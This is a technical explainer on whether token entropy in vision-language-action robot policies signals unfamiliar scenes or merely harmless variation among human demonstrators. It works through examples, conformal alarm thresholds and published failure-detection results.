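# Action-token entropy and epistemic uncertainty in robot policies trained on varied human demonstrations

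## How a robot policy expresses uncertainty about its next action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the robot's own state (arm position and gripper opening), and it outputs the robot's next movements. A VLA is one kind of policy, which is the term in robotics for any rule that maps observations to actions. VLAs learn from recordings of people steering robots through tasks, and people do the same task in different ways. For example, one demonstrator might pick up a mug by the handle and another by the rim. A policy that has learned from both spreads its probability over both grasps, and entropy is the standard measure of that spread.

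The entropy of a policy's predictions can be high when every option is fine, and low when the policy strongly favors a wrong movement. Engineers would like to use high entropy as a warning that the robot may need to stop or call a person, but these cases can make that warning misleading. What engineers can learn from entropy depends on where the probabilities come from.

### From demonstrations to action tokens

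VLAs mostly learn by imitation, or behaviour cloning. Each training example pairs one observation with the action the demonstrator took at that moment, and training adjusts the network to predict those actions. The procedure does not reward finishing the task. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded episodes.

OpenVLA's backbone is a language model, which predicts symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so continuous movement has to be converted into symbols. Each action is a list of seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins of equal width and represents an action as seven bin numbers, called action tokens. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, because a few extreme recordings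 would otherwise widen the bins and make every movement less precise. If the range for forward motion were 4 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide.

*RT-2* (2023) used this scheme before OpenVLA, also with 256 uniform bins, and restricted the network to valid action tokens whenever it controlled a robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example of the output. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists per-dimension binning as the simplest way to tokenize actions.

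The network produces tokens one after another, as a language model does, and for each token it outputs a probability for every bin. The training loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the demonstrator's bin. Suppose six in ten demonstrators choose bin 90 in some recurring situation and the other four choose bin 140. The average loss is lowest when the network gives the two bins probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so a well-trained policy reproduces the mix among its demonstrators.

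Ideally, a policy's token probabilities would reflect how much the demonstrators' actions differ. OpenVLA reports that its model was trained for 27 passes over the data, and that performance on real robots kept rising until the model predicted more than 95% of the training tokens correctly. A network that fits individual recordings this closely may well put more probability on a single action than the differences between demonstrators justify.

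Token entropy condenses the probabilities for one token into a single number:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the bins, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. If the network gives one bin a probability of 0.90 and two others 0.05 each, the first bin contributes 0.095 and the other two contribute 0.150 each, so H is 0.39 nats. Entropy is zero when all the probability is in one bin, and reaches its maximum of ln 256, or 5.55 nats, when the probability is spread evenly over all 256 bins.

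An action has seven tokens, so a score for the whole action has to combine seven entropies. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, average them. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, tries both the average and the maximum. The two can differ widely. If the token in the example is the only uncertain one of the seven, the maximum is 0.39 nats and the average is 0.06. Either score takes little compute, since one prediction of the action yields all the probabilities it needs.

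Entropy also ignores the distance between bins. If a token's probability is spread evenly over ten neighbouring bins, each 0.16 millimetres wide, its entropy is 2.30 nats, even though the candidate movements differ by less than 1.6 millimetres. If the probability is split evenly between the two ends of the range, where the movements are in opposite directions, the entropy is only 0.69 nats.

### Policies without token probabilities

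Many current VLAs do not produce probabilities over action tokens. According to Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, the field has mostly converged on a design in which a vision-language backbone feeds a second component, the action expert, that learns by flow matching. *π0* (2024) describes an early VLA of this type, which outputs an action chunk of 50 future actions as continuous numbers.

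Training works as follows. The procedure takes a demonstrated chunk, mixes it with random noise in a random proportion, and has the network predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstrated chunk. Together these directions form a velocity field. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the field in ten small steps:

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

Here o is the observation, v is the learned velocity, and A(τ) is the chunk at stage τ, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished movement). A flow-matching policy represents several valid actions through its starting noise, since different draws can lead to different movements. For example, the policy may reach the handle of the mug from one draw and the rim from another.

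The policy does not produce a table of probabilities at any step. It defines a probability density over chunks only implicitly. Computing that density requires the divergence of the velocity field along the path from noise to action, which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues consider too computationally demanding in high dimensions, and a chunk in π0 holds 50 × 18 = 900 numbers. The word "token" can mislead here, because *π0* uses it for any slot in the network's sequence, including the slots that carry continuous actions. Those slots have no bins, so they have no token entropy in the sense used above.

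If a policy generates actions from random noise instead of outputting token probabilities, its uncertainty can be estimated by running it several times on the same observation, with different noise each time, and measuring how much the results differ. Counting how often each outcome occurs estimates the distribution that a token-based policy would output directly. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) call their version action-chunk entropy (ACE) in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. For each future step in the chunk, they sort the sampled hand positions into small cells, compute the entropy from the fraction of samples in each cell, and add up the entropies over all steps.

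Variance is a simpler measure than entropy, and *SAFE* includes it. Römer, Kobras and colleagues object that variance grows with the distance between valid options. If the samples form two tight groups that are far apart, their variance is large even when every sample is a good movement. Entropy does not increase with that distance, though it still rises with the number of groups.

*SAFE* reports that drawing ten action samples instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.52 and π0-FAST, a related policy that outputs tokens, by a factor of 2.21. With only ten samples, the entropy estimate at any one step cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however scattered the underlying distribution is.

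Some models output both action tokens and continuous actions. The VLA in *π∗0.6* (2025) learns from continuous actions and a tokenized version of the same actions, but its action expert does not receive the tokens, and the model predicts the two independently. The entropy of those tokens would therefore describe a movement that the robot does not carry out. For diffusion-based policies, which also turn noise into actions, Valle and colleagues extract token probabilities from a stage before the diffusion process so that they can apply one formula to every model in their study. Each model needs to be tested to see whether such probabilities are informative about its final movement.

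### Two kinds of uncertainty

Spread in a policy's predictions can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data itself. If half the demonstrators pick up the mug by the handle and half by the rim, the split will remain after ten thousand more recordings. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, also count randomness in physical contact as aleatoric.

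A robot policy's epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge about which action the demonstrations imply in the present situation. A robot trained only on recordings of opaque mugs faces this uncertainty when someone hands it a wine glass, and fifty demonstrations with wine glasses might remove most of it. Asking a person for help or more demonstrations makes sense in this case, but it wastes time when the policy is uncertain only because some demonstrators grasped a mug by the handle and others by the rim.

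How could anyone measure missing knowledge? The usual answer is to ask what other policies the same recordings would have allowed. Train several networks on the same data from different starting points. Where the recordings settle the matter, the networks should agree, and where recordings are sparse they have room to differ. Suppose there are M such plausible models, that model m predicts the distribution p_m for the next action, and that p̄ is the average of these distributions. Then

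H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models. It measures the spread within each model's prediction and estimates the aleatoric part. The last term, I, is the mutual information between the action and the choice of model. It measures how much the prediction depends on which plausible model is used, and it is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

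If all the models predict the same distribution, I is zero, however wide that distribution is. If each model puts all its probability on a different action, the average entropy is zero and I reaches its maximum, ln M.

When M is 1, the averaged prediction is the model's own prediction, so the two entropies are equal and I is zero in every scene, however strange. The decomposition therefore needs more than one plausible model. A single model's entropy can still be computed but cannot be separated into its parts, so a harmless choice between two routes can score higher than an unfamiliar scene. Keller and colleagues similarly write that a single model's entropy cannot, by design, capture the uncertainty about that model's own function. They add that such scores may still correlate, for indirect reasons, with how well the training data cover a situation.

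An estimate from several models is still approximate. The full set of plausible models is described by a posterior distribution over the network's weights, which is infeasible to compute for a large VLA, and a handful of trained networks is a small sample from it. If all of them make the same mistake, I is zero and does not reveal the mistake.

For continuous actions, Lee and Har (2026) split the variance in a similar way in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The total variance of the predicted action equals the average variance within each model plus the variance of the models' mean predictions. Repeated sampling from one flow-matching policy captures only the variance within that model, because the noise changes from draw to draw while the weights stay fixed. Lee and Har therefore treat it as mainly aleatoric. Estimating the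 second term requires varying something about the model itself. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, for instance, compare the velocity fields of separately fine-tuned policies, a measure they call velocity-field disagreement.

### From a score to an alarm

Any of these quantities can serve as the score for a runtime failure detector, which monitors the robot and raises an alarm when the task seems likely to fail. The detector computes a score each time the policy plans. Scores fluctuate from step to step, so most detectors smooth them over a short window. Lee and Har average the last five. Römer, Kobras and colleagues add up the scores in a sliding window. When they used only the current step's score, with a sensitive threshold, the detector they tested flagged most successful runs as failures. If a detector instead adds up all scores since the start of the run, the alarm comes late and mostly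 reflects duration, because failed runs tend to last longer and so have larger totals.

The alarm goes off as soon as the smoothed score crosses a threshold. One crossing is enough, so the highest score of a run decides whether the detector flags it. To set the threshold, researchers use conformal prediction, a method that needs only a collection of successful runs. They record the highest score in each of N such runs, sort these N values from smallest to largest, and choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th smallest value, with

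k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In their simulations Lee and Har calibrate on 50 successful runs with α = 0.05. The formula gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so k is 49 and the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 values. The reasoning behind the rule is short. If a new successful run is comparable with the calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. A false alarm requires one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%.

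With fewer calibration runs, the rule sets the threshold more coarsely. Lee and Har used 20 runs in their real-robot experiment, so k was 20 and the threshold was the highest calibration score. With fewer than 19 runs at the same α, k exceeds N and no finite threshold provides the guarantee.

The guarantee limits false alarms only on successful runs that resemble the calibration runs. It does not bound missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Römer, Kobras and colleagues acknowledge that bounding misses would require examples of failure, which they avoid collecting because staged failures endanger the robot and its surroundings. The guarantee also does not hold when the scene changes. Lee and Har set their threshold in familiar scenes and apply it unchanged to altered ones, where its performance can be judged only from measured results. They also keep the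 threshold constant throughout a run because an altered scene can change the robot's pace. Römer, Kobras and colleagues and *SAFE* let it vary with time because normal scores rise and fall as a task progresses.

Researchers need failed runs to evaluate a detector. They mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for an uninformative score. Balanced accuracy evaluates the detector at one threshold by averaging the share of failed runs it flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag.

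The runs usually come from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm carries out household tasks from written instructions. Its commonly used suites have ten tasks each, and the hardest, LIBERO-10, consists of long tasks with several stages. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect memorized responses, and introduces altered versions. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official protocol, running 200 episodes in each suite for each of four types of change (object, position, semantic and task). The alterations differ greatly in severity. The flow-matching policy that Lee and Har tested succeeded in 97.8% of runs when the objects in the Spatial suite only looked different, and in 11.0% when the objects in LIBERO-10 had moved.

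## Why entropy can rank a safe choice above an unfamiliar scene

A policy that imitates people perfectly has high entropy wherever those people acted differently from one another. In a scene unlike any of the recordings, its entropy may be high or low, because training does not determine it. An entropy alarm can therefore react more strongly to a harmless choice than to an unfamiliar scene.

### Training rewards the demonstrators' mix

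Suppose a robot has to carry a cup past a box in the middle of a table. Half the demonstrators went around the box on the left and half on the right, and both routes are safe. Let q be the share of demonstrators who took each direction, and p the probability the policy gives it. The average cross-entropy loss in this situation is

−Σ q log p = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which training cannot change. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrators' shares. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving the policy's probabilities towards those shares, and a policy that matches them has the same entropy as the demonstrators' choices. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Mazza, Datres and colleagues,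 2026) gives the general result that, with unlimited data, maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrated actions is equivalent to minimizing this divergence, averaged over all observations in the data.

At the box, a policy that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, the lowest possible. A policy that gave left 0.95 and right 0.05 would carry the cup past the box just as safely, but its loss would be 1.52 nats, because its loss on each demonstration that went right would be −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. Cross-entropy training therefore discourages confidence where demonstrators split, even when confidence is harmless.

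The training loss averages only over observations in the recordings, so it doesn't directly constrain the policy's action probabilities in a scene that no demonstrator encountered. Those probabilities depend on how the network extrapolates, and may favor one action strongly or spread over many.

This argument assumes that the same situation comes up many times with different actions, but almost every camera image in a robot dataset is unique and comes with exactly one action. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with synthetic datasets of 1,000 samples, where more actions per observation means fewer observations. Ordinary demonstrations are at the extreme of one action per observation. A flexible enough network could push its training loss close to zero by assigning each image its recorded action. It learns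 the even mix only if it treats similar images from runs that went left and runs that went right as the same situation.

### One fork and one unfamiliar scene

Assume for now that the policy has learned the mix. At the box, it gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Suppose the box is then replaced with a glass vase, which appears in none of the recordings. The policy extrapolates and gives left 0.95 and right 0.05, so its entropy is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 3.00, or 0.20 nats. Suppose also that the vase has a handle on the left that will catch the cup. The policy's entropy is more than three times as high at the box as at the vase, even though either route works at the box and the policy will probably fail at the vase.

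These scores are easier to read as e^H, the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. This number is 2.0 at the box and 1.2 at the vase. Both figures correctly describe the policy's predictions, but neither depends on whether any recordings support those predictions.

Dividing the entropy by its maximum does not fix the ranking, because for an action token with 256 bins both scores shrink by the same factor of 5.55. Where the number of options varies, the division can make the score less reliable. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) describes a simulated policy that groups the demonstrated routes into clusters and divides its entropy over the clusters by the logarithm of their number. When the robot's start positions varied more, the same two routes were split into about 30 clusters instead of 12. The larger divisor pushed the score below its threshold, and the share of episodes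 in which the policy treated the choice as open fell from 100% to 22%, even though the network still divided its probability fairly evenly between the two routes.

Suppose we train a second network, B, on the same recordings as the original network, A, but from different starting weights. The recordings contain many runs past the box in both directions, so B also predicts 0.5 and 0.5 there. The recordings don't determine what a network should predict for the vase, and B happens to extrapolate the opposite way from A.

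| | Box (familiar fork) | Vase (unfamiliar scene) |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, left / right | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Network B, left / right | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Entropy of A alone | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.49 |

Mutual information correctly ranks the vase above the box. It is the entropy of A and B's averaged predictions minus the average entropy of the individual networks. The entropy of the averaged predictions is 0.69 for both the box and the vase, so using two networks does not separate them without the subtraction. The average individual entropy is 0.69 at the box and 0.20 at the vase, which leaves a mutual information of 0 at the box and 0.49 at the vase.

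These numbers are illustrative, and other values would weaken the contrast. Two networks trained on finite data would not agree exactly at the box. If A predicted 0.55 and 0.45 there and B predicted the reverse, the mutual information would be 0.005. At the vase, B might only be less sure than A, with 0.60 for left and 0.40 for right. The mutual information would then be 0.10, still about twenty times the value at the box. But if B extrapolated exactly as A did, the mutual information at the vase would be zero and would not show that the scene was unfamiliar.

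A single policy's entropy can also do better than in this example, because policies sometimes spread their probability over more actions in unfamiliar scenes. If the vase led A to spread its probability evenly over four directions, the entropy would be 1.39, twice the value at the box, and the ranking would be correct. If A instead gave two directions a probability of 0.5 each, the two scores would tie. The example shows that entropy can fail in this way, but how often it does depends on how real policies behave in scenes unlike their training data.

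A fork still carries some risk. Each route past the box is safe, but a robot that switches routes halfway may hit it. In Yang's simulated obstacle task, with widely varied start positions and replanning at every step, a policy that seldom fixed its route at the fork switched routes 1.38 times per episode, compared with 0.35 for a version that usually did. With less frequent replanning, usually fixing the route at the fork raised the success rate from 74% to 91%. High entropy at a fork may therefore be a useful sign that a policy is prone to switching routes, in which case the remedy is to keep to one.

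### The same numbers with an alarm threshold

A detector for this example could score each run by its highest single-step entropy. Suppose that runs that pass neither a box nor a vase peak at about 0.10. Engineers calibrate the detector on 50 successful runs with α = 0.05, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score, or the second-highest.

If two or more of the calibration runs pass a box, the two highest scores are both 0.69, which sets the threshold at 0.69. A run that meets the vase scores 0.20 and raises no alarm. The conformal guarantee still holds, because it covers only false alarms. This outcome is likely even when forks are uncommon. If one successful run in ten passes a box, the probability that at least two of the 50 calibration runs do is 97%, and if one in twenty does, the probability is 72%.

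Suppose instead that the engineers calibrate on an empty table. All 50 scores are then near 0.10, and so is the threshold. A single run past a box would not change this, because the rule ignores the highest score. Once the robot works on tables with boxes, every fork sets off the alarm. The guarantee does not cover these runs because they differ from the calibration runs. The vase also sets off the alarm, but an operator would struggle to distinguish that alarm from the harmless ones. If 40 of 100 working runs pass a box and five meet a vase, the detector flags 45 runs, of which 40 are harmless.

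No threshold works, because it must be below 0.20 to catch the vase, and any threshold that low also flags every fork, at 0.69. Both the false alarms and the missed failures occur because the score adds choice and ignorance together, so changing α only trades one kind of error for the other. If the engineers had used mutual information, runs past a box would score about 0.005, the threshold would stay close to zero with or without boxes in the calibration set, and the vase would exceed it at 0.49.

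Smoothing reduces the problem when a fork is brief. Suppose the detector averages entropy over five steps, as Lee and Har's does, and only one step falls on the fork while the others score 0.10. The fork's average is then 0.22, still slightly above the vase's if the vase keeps entropy at 0.20 for all five steps. With a ten-step window, the fork's average drops to 0.16 and the vase correctly ranks higher. This works only if forks are brief and unfamiliar scenes last. A long window also delays the alarm, so the cup may reach the vase first.

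The example also shows that AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, can be high even when the detector catches no failures. Suppose all failures happen at the vase and one successful run in ten passes a box. A failed run then outscores nine out of ten successful runs, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the conformal threshold from 50 such successful runs is 0.69 in 97% of cases, and at that threshold the detector catches no failures. If half the successful runs pass a box, the AUROC falls to 0.50, although neither the policy nor the score has changed.

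### Where demonstrations branch

The available measurements give different impressions of how often robots meet forks. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, argue that people's actions branch only in certain phases of a task. Their clearest case is a simulated navigation task in which the demonstrated paths split at a junction towards four passages, while in the narrow gates there is only one sensible way to move. To find the branching phases without labels, they take each moment in the recordings, look up the moments that followed the most similar recent movements, and average the distances between the next action chunks. This average, called dispersion, is small when similar histories continue in the same way and large at a junction.

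MARS uses dispersion to set how much random noise the policy uses. Where dispersion is high, generation starts mostly from noise, as in ordinary flow matching. Elsewhere, it starts mostly from the robot's recent movements. In simulation, the policy divided its runs among the demonstrated options about as evenly as a standard flow-matching policy did, while using less noise in most phases. This supports the claim that most phases offer little choice. But Jia and colleagues designed several of the tasks to contain a choice, so the experiments don't measure how common choices are in everyday work. Dispersion also compares past movements but not images. Two runs that began alike and then reached for mugs in different places would count as a branch, even though each demonstrator had only one sensible action.

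*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) uses a cruder measure. It groups the demonstrated states into ten clusters and the actions into another ten, then computes the share of states whose action falls in the most common action cluster for their state cluster. This share would be 1 if similar states always led to the same type of action and about 0.1 if actions were unrelated to states. It is 0.63 for picking up an object with a robot arm, 0.55 for pushing one, 0.42 for a walking robot and 0.30 for turning a block in a robotic hand.

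The ratio for the picking task probably overstates how much the demonstrations branch. Taken at face value, it means that more than a third of the states come with something other than the usual action. But with only ten clusters for the whole task, a hand just above the object and a hand a few centimetres to the side may fall into the same cluster, even though their positions require different movements. The hand-rotation task has the lowest ratio and also by far the most complicated states, with 68 numbers each, so ten clusters describe it especially coarsely. The demonstrations also come from software agents trained by trial and error, so the ratios do not measure how much people vary.

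For each observation, Mazza and colleagues collect the action chunks that followed nearby observations, group them into clusters, and count the clusters that hold at least 2.5% of the chunks. On four synthetic tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 true options, this gave counts of 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On common simulation benchmarks, using chunks of 30 steps, the averages were close to one: 1.01 for Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place), 1.03 for LIBERO, 1.07 for Meta-World and 1.23 for Franka Kitchen. The average was higher, at 2.27, on their own dataset, in which a surgical robot grasps tissue in one of two ways.

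The estimate also depends on the length of the chunk. For the tissue task it was only 1.47 with chunks of ten steps, because the two ways of grasping begin similarly. Mazza and colleagues conclude that branching depends on how far ahead one looks. For the same reason, a policy that predicts only its next action would show a choice of route only around the point where the routes diverge.

*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) also finds little branching on common benchmarks, using a different test. When the experimenters replaced a policy's sampled actions with their mean, performance did not fall meaningfully. If those actions had split between two routes around an obstacle, their mean would have pointed straight at the obstacle. The paper attributes the lack of visible branching to high-dimensional observations and comparatively few demonstrations, and allows that some hidden variety may remain.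 If this is right, demonstrators may have acted differently rather than agreed, as a simpler explanation would suggest, but no two scenes matched in every detail, so the data never contains two actions for the same observation.

Forks may still matter on LIBERO, where most failure detectors are tested, even though the average number of options there is close to one. The alarm depends on the highest score in a run, while the estimates average over all moments. For example, a 200-step run with two options at five steps and one option at the rest has an average of 1.025, almost the same as the LIBERO figure, but a single fork is enough to raise its highest score to 0.69. The same average could also come from a few heavily branched runs among many with no forks. To tell how forks affect a threshold, one would need to know the share of successful runs that contain at least one.

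### Whether trained policies keep the branches

The worked example assumed that a trained policy reproduces the demonstrators' mix of strategies at the box. *Physical AI* cautions that whether a policy keeps distinct strategies depends on the information it receives, how it is trained and how it generates actions.

Some policies do preserve the different options in their demonstrations. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) presents a policy that first chooses among clusters of actions and then adds a continuous correction. In a driving simulation and a block-pushing task, it produced every option in the demonstrations, though not always in the same proportions. In the navigation task of Jia and colleagues, 100 runs of a standard flow-matching policy used the four passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. The entropy of that split is 1.38 nats, just below the maximum of 1.39 (ln 4). With the same demonstrations,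 adding a second training loss that rewarded accurate reconstruction of the recorded actions changed the counts to 10, 36, 40 and 4 and lowered the entropy to 1.11.

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They trained diffusion policies on Push-T from a starting position in which the block must turn by 180 degrees, so pushing clockwise or counterclockwise works equally well. They also paired demonstrations with their mirror images to give both directions equal weight in every training batch. Of ten policies trained from different random seeds, eight pushed in only one direction in all 50 test runs. On average, a policy pushed in its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and that direction differed from seed to seed.

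The collapse occurred in several tasks. In two simulated tasks where either arm could act, the preferred arm accounted for 96.7% and 95.6% of runs. In two tasks with four valid strategies, one strategy never appeared. On a real humanoid robot, the policies always used the same hand, although the demonstrations were evenly divided between the two hands.

To test whether diffusion itself was at fault, Zhang and colleagues built a reference version that computes each denoising step directly from the demonstrations instead of using a trained network. From the same 256 noise samples, the reference produced movements resembling 174 different demonstrated chunks in both directions, while the trained networks' movements resembled 2.6 chunks on average. Diffusion can therefore represent both directions, even though the trained networks fail to.

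In the proposed explanation, training adds a random noise sample to each demonstrated chunk, and strong enough noise makes clockwise and counterclockwise chunks look alike. The best prediction is then their average. As the noise fades, the network has to switch from the average to one direction, depending on small differences in its input. The trained networks responded to those differences only 5.6% as strongly as the reference, so a slight imbalance from training could pull nearly every sample in the same direction. Flow-matching policies such as π0 also pair actions with random noise and might behave the same way, but these experiments did not include a large VLA.

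Such a collapse is hard to detect from success rates. The Push-T policies still covered 95% of the target on average, because one working direction is enough. Mazza and colleagues saw the same in tissue grasping, where one policy kept only one of two ways of grasping but still succeeded in 85% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the pairing so that similar chunks receive similar noise, and the share of Push-T runs that took the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35%. When the task was to rotate an object with a QR code, however, the recovered strategy succeeded in only 40% of its runs, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%. A movement that was safe for the demonstrators may therefore be risky for a policy that has learned it poorly, so the spread at a fork is harmless only if the policy can carry out each option.

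Policies that turn noise into actions may also produce invalid movements at forks, because small changes in the noise usually produce small changes in the movement. Somewhere between the noise that leads left and the noise that leads right, there may be noise that leads straight into the box. Mazza and colleagues prove that a policy whose output changes only gradually with the noise cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated options. In their two navigation tasks with 16 routes, around half of the intermediate noise values produced invalid paths, and the policies succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs. When samples from such a policy scatter at a fork, some of them may be movements that no demonstrator would have made. A policy with action tokens can avoid this by giving the bins in between almost no probability.

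Token-style predictions can have low entropy even where demonstrators chose differently, as another result from Yang shows. In a simulated task, half the demonstrators pushed an object from the inside and half from the outside, and each demonstration had its own object layout. The layout was almost no help in predicting the choice, since predictions based on the five most similar scenes were right only 52.1% of the time. Yet the network that assigned probabilities to the options had a median entropy of 0.003 at the decision point. It had probably memorized the choice paired with each layout, which is possible when every scene comes with a single action. An exploratory variant was trained instead on the mix of choices in the ten most similar demonstrations. This raised the share of episodes in which the network treated the choice as open from 3% to 59%, with almost no change in success. The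 evidence is limited to simulation and a small network that receives object positions instead of images, but the conditions that produced it are common in robot learning.

Long training may have a similar effect. On real robots, Jia and colleagues saw flow-matching policies come to favour a single option when demonstrations were few or training went on too long. They suspect that the policies overfit to incidental details such as the robot's exact starting pose or the background. A training run as long as OpenVLA's leaves plenty of time for such overfitting. None of these studies measured a large VLA's token entropy at points where demonstrators are known to have chosen different actions, so it is still unclear how much of their variety such a model retains.

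A policy's entropy can therefore understate how much the demonstrators varied, so a low score at a fork doesn't prove that they agreed. This can even make the alarm look better. A policy that splits its probability 97.6 to 2.4, the average split on Push-T, has an entropy of 0.11 at a fork. That is below the 0.20 at the vase, so the ranking would be correct, but only because the policy had almost lost one of its two safe options.

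Comparing separately trained networks would then wrongly rank the box as more uncertain than the vase. If network A goes left at the box with probability 0.976 and network B goes right with the same probability, their mutual information is 0.58, higher than the 0.49 at the vase. The 0.58 is calculated from the Push-T average, not measured. This false alarm would occur because each network has settled on one direction by chance instead of keeping both as options. Variants derived from one trained policy, such as Lee and Har's perturbed copies, might avoid it by sharing that policy's preferred direction.

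## The case for reading token entropy in context

Comparing separately trained networks requires several copies of a very large model, and the comparison can still misjudge points where the demonstrations diverge. Some researchers therefore use the entropy of a single policy but interpret it in context. They argue that entropy rises at many harmless moments, so a detector has to account for how long it stays high and what the robot is doing then.

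### What a single prediction provides

Token entropy is attractive mainly because it takes little extra computation. A token-based policy already computes its probabilities to choose an action, so entropy needs no second model and no extra run of the first. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that their entropy-based score adds no measurable delay at OpenVLA's normal control rate. Methods that rerun the model quickly become demanding on hardware. Valle and colleagues used one that measures how much the action varies across repeated predictions from the same input, and stopped at four repetitions because their hardware could not load more copies of the model.

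An engineer may also have access only to token probabilities. Commercial interfaces often give no access to a model's internal activations, as Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues note in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026).

Some evidence also links uncertainty to poor performance. Valle and colleagues ran three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA) on four simulated tasks: picking up an object, moving one object near another, stacking, and placing one object inside another. Two engineers rated each of the 908 successful runs as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers compared these ratings with eight uncertainty metrics and five measures of movement quality, and several of the metrics correlated moderately to strongly with the ratings.

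Four of the uncertainty metrics use token probabilities: entropy, one minus the highest probability, one minus the gap between the two highest probabilities, and one minus the sum of the squared probabilities (DeepGini). The table shows their values for the earlier example, in which the policy gives left and right probabilities of 0.50 each at the familiar box, and 0.95 and 0.05 at the unfamiliar vase.

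| Metric | Box | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the highest probability | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One minus the gap between the top two | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| DeepGini | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.20 |

All four measures are higher for the harmless box than for the vase, and the ratio is smallest for entropy. Replacing entropy with another summary of the same probabilities therefore does not help.

The ratings are also weak evidence about failure, because every rated run succeeded. For most tasks, the rating guide reserved the top grade for runs without hesitation. A robot that wavered between two safe routes would have received a lower rating, so a metric could correlate with the ratings partly because it responds to choices between valid routes.

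According to Tang and colleagues, the workshop paper *Ask Before You Act* (Karli, Kurumisawa and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses token-level entropy in π0-FAST to trigger human intervention. Evaluating such a trigger requires knowing how many of its calls to a person occur only because the robot had several workable actions to choose from.

### Simple scores perform close to chance

*SAFE* tested four token scores on LIBERO-10, the suite of long household tasks. The scores were the average and maximum entropy of the tokens in an action, and the average and maximum of −log p, where p is the probability of the token the policy chose. Each run's score was its highest value at any step. For comparison, the experimenters trained a small network on the policy's internal activations, using runs labelled as successes or failures. They held out three of the ten tasks as unseen and repeated the test with three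 different splits. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | OpenVLA, seen tasks | OpenVLA, unseen tasks | π0-FAST, seen tasks | π0-FAST, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Average −log p | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Maximum −log p | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Trained detector (recurrent version) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

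The token scores perform at about chance level on OpenVLA and somewhat better, though unevenly, on π0-FAST. They are not fitted to the seen tasks, so the rise in maximum entropy from 0.47 to 0.63 can only reflect how the tasks were grouped.

Even these figures may overstate the token scores' performance. A LIBERO run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time runs out, so failed runs have more steps to reach a high value. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues removed this advantage by scoring every run of a task only up to the length of the shortest one. On unseen tasks, average entropy then had an AUROC of 0.47 for OpenVLA and 0.46 for π0-FAST.

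However, the comparison with the trained detector is uneven because that detector had labelled failures and richer inputs. The comparison shows that simple token scores work poorly, but the token probabilities may still contain useful information that the scores omit.

### Finding the worst few seconds of a run

Tang and colleagues argue that the usual method, averaging entropy over all steps of a run and all seven action tokens, discards useful information. This average had an AUROC of 0.47 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, and they call its weakness the averaging trap.

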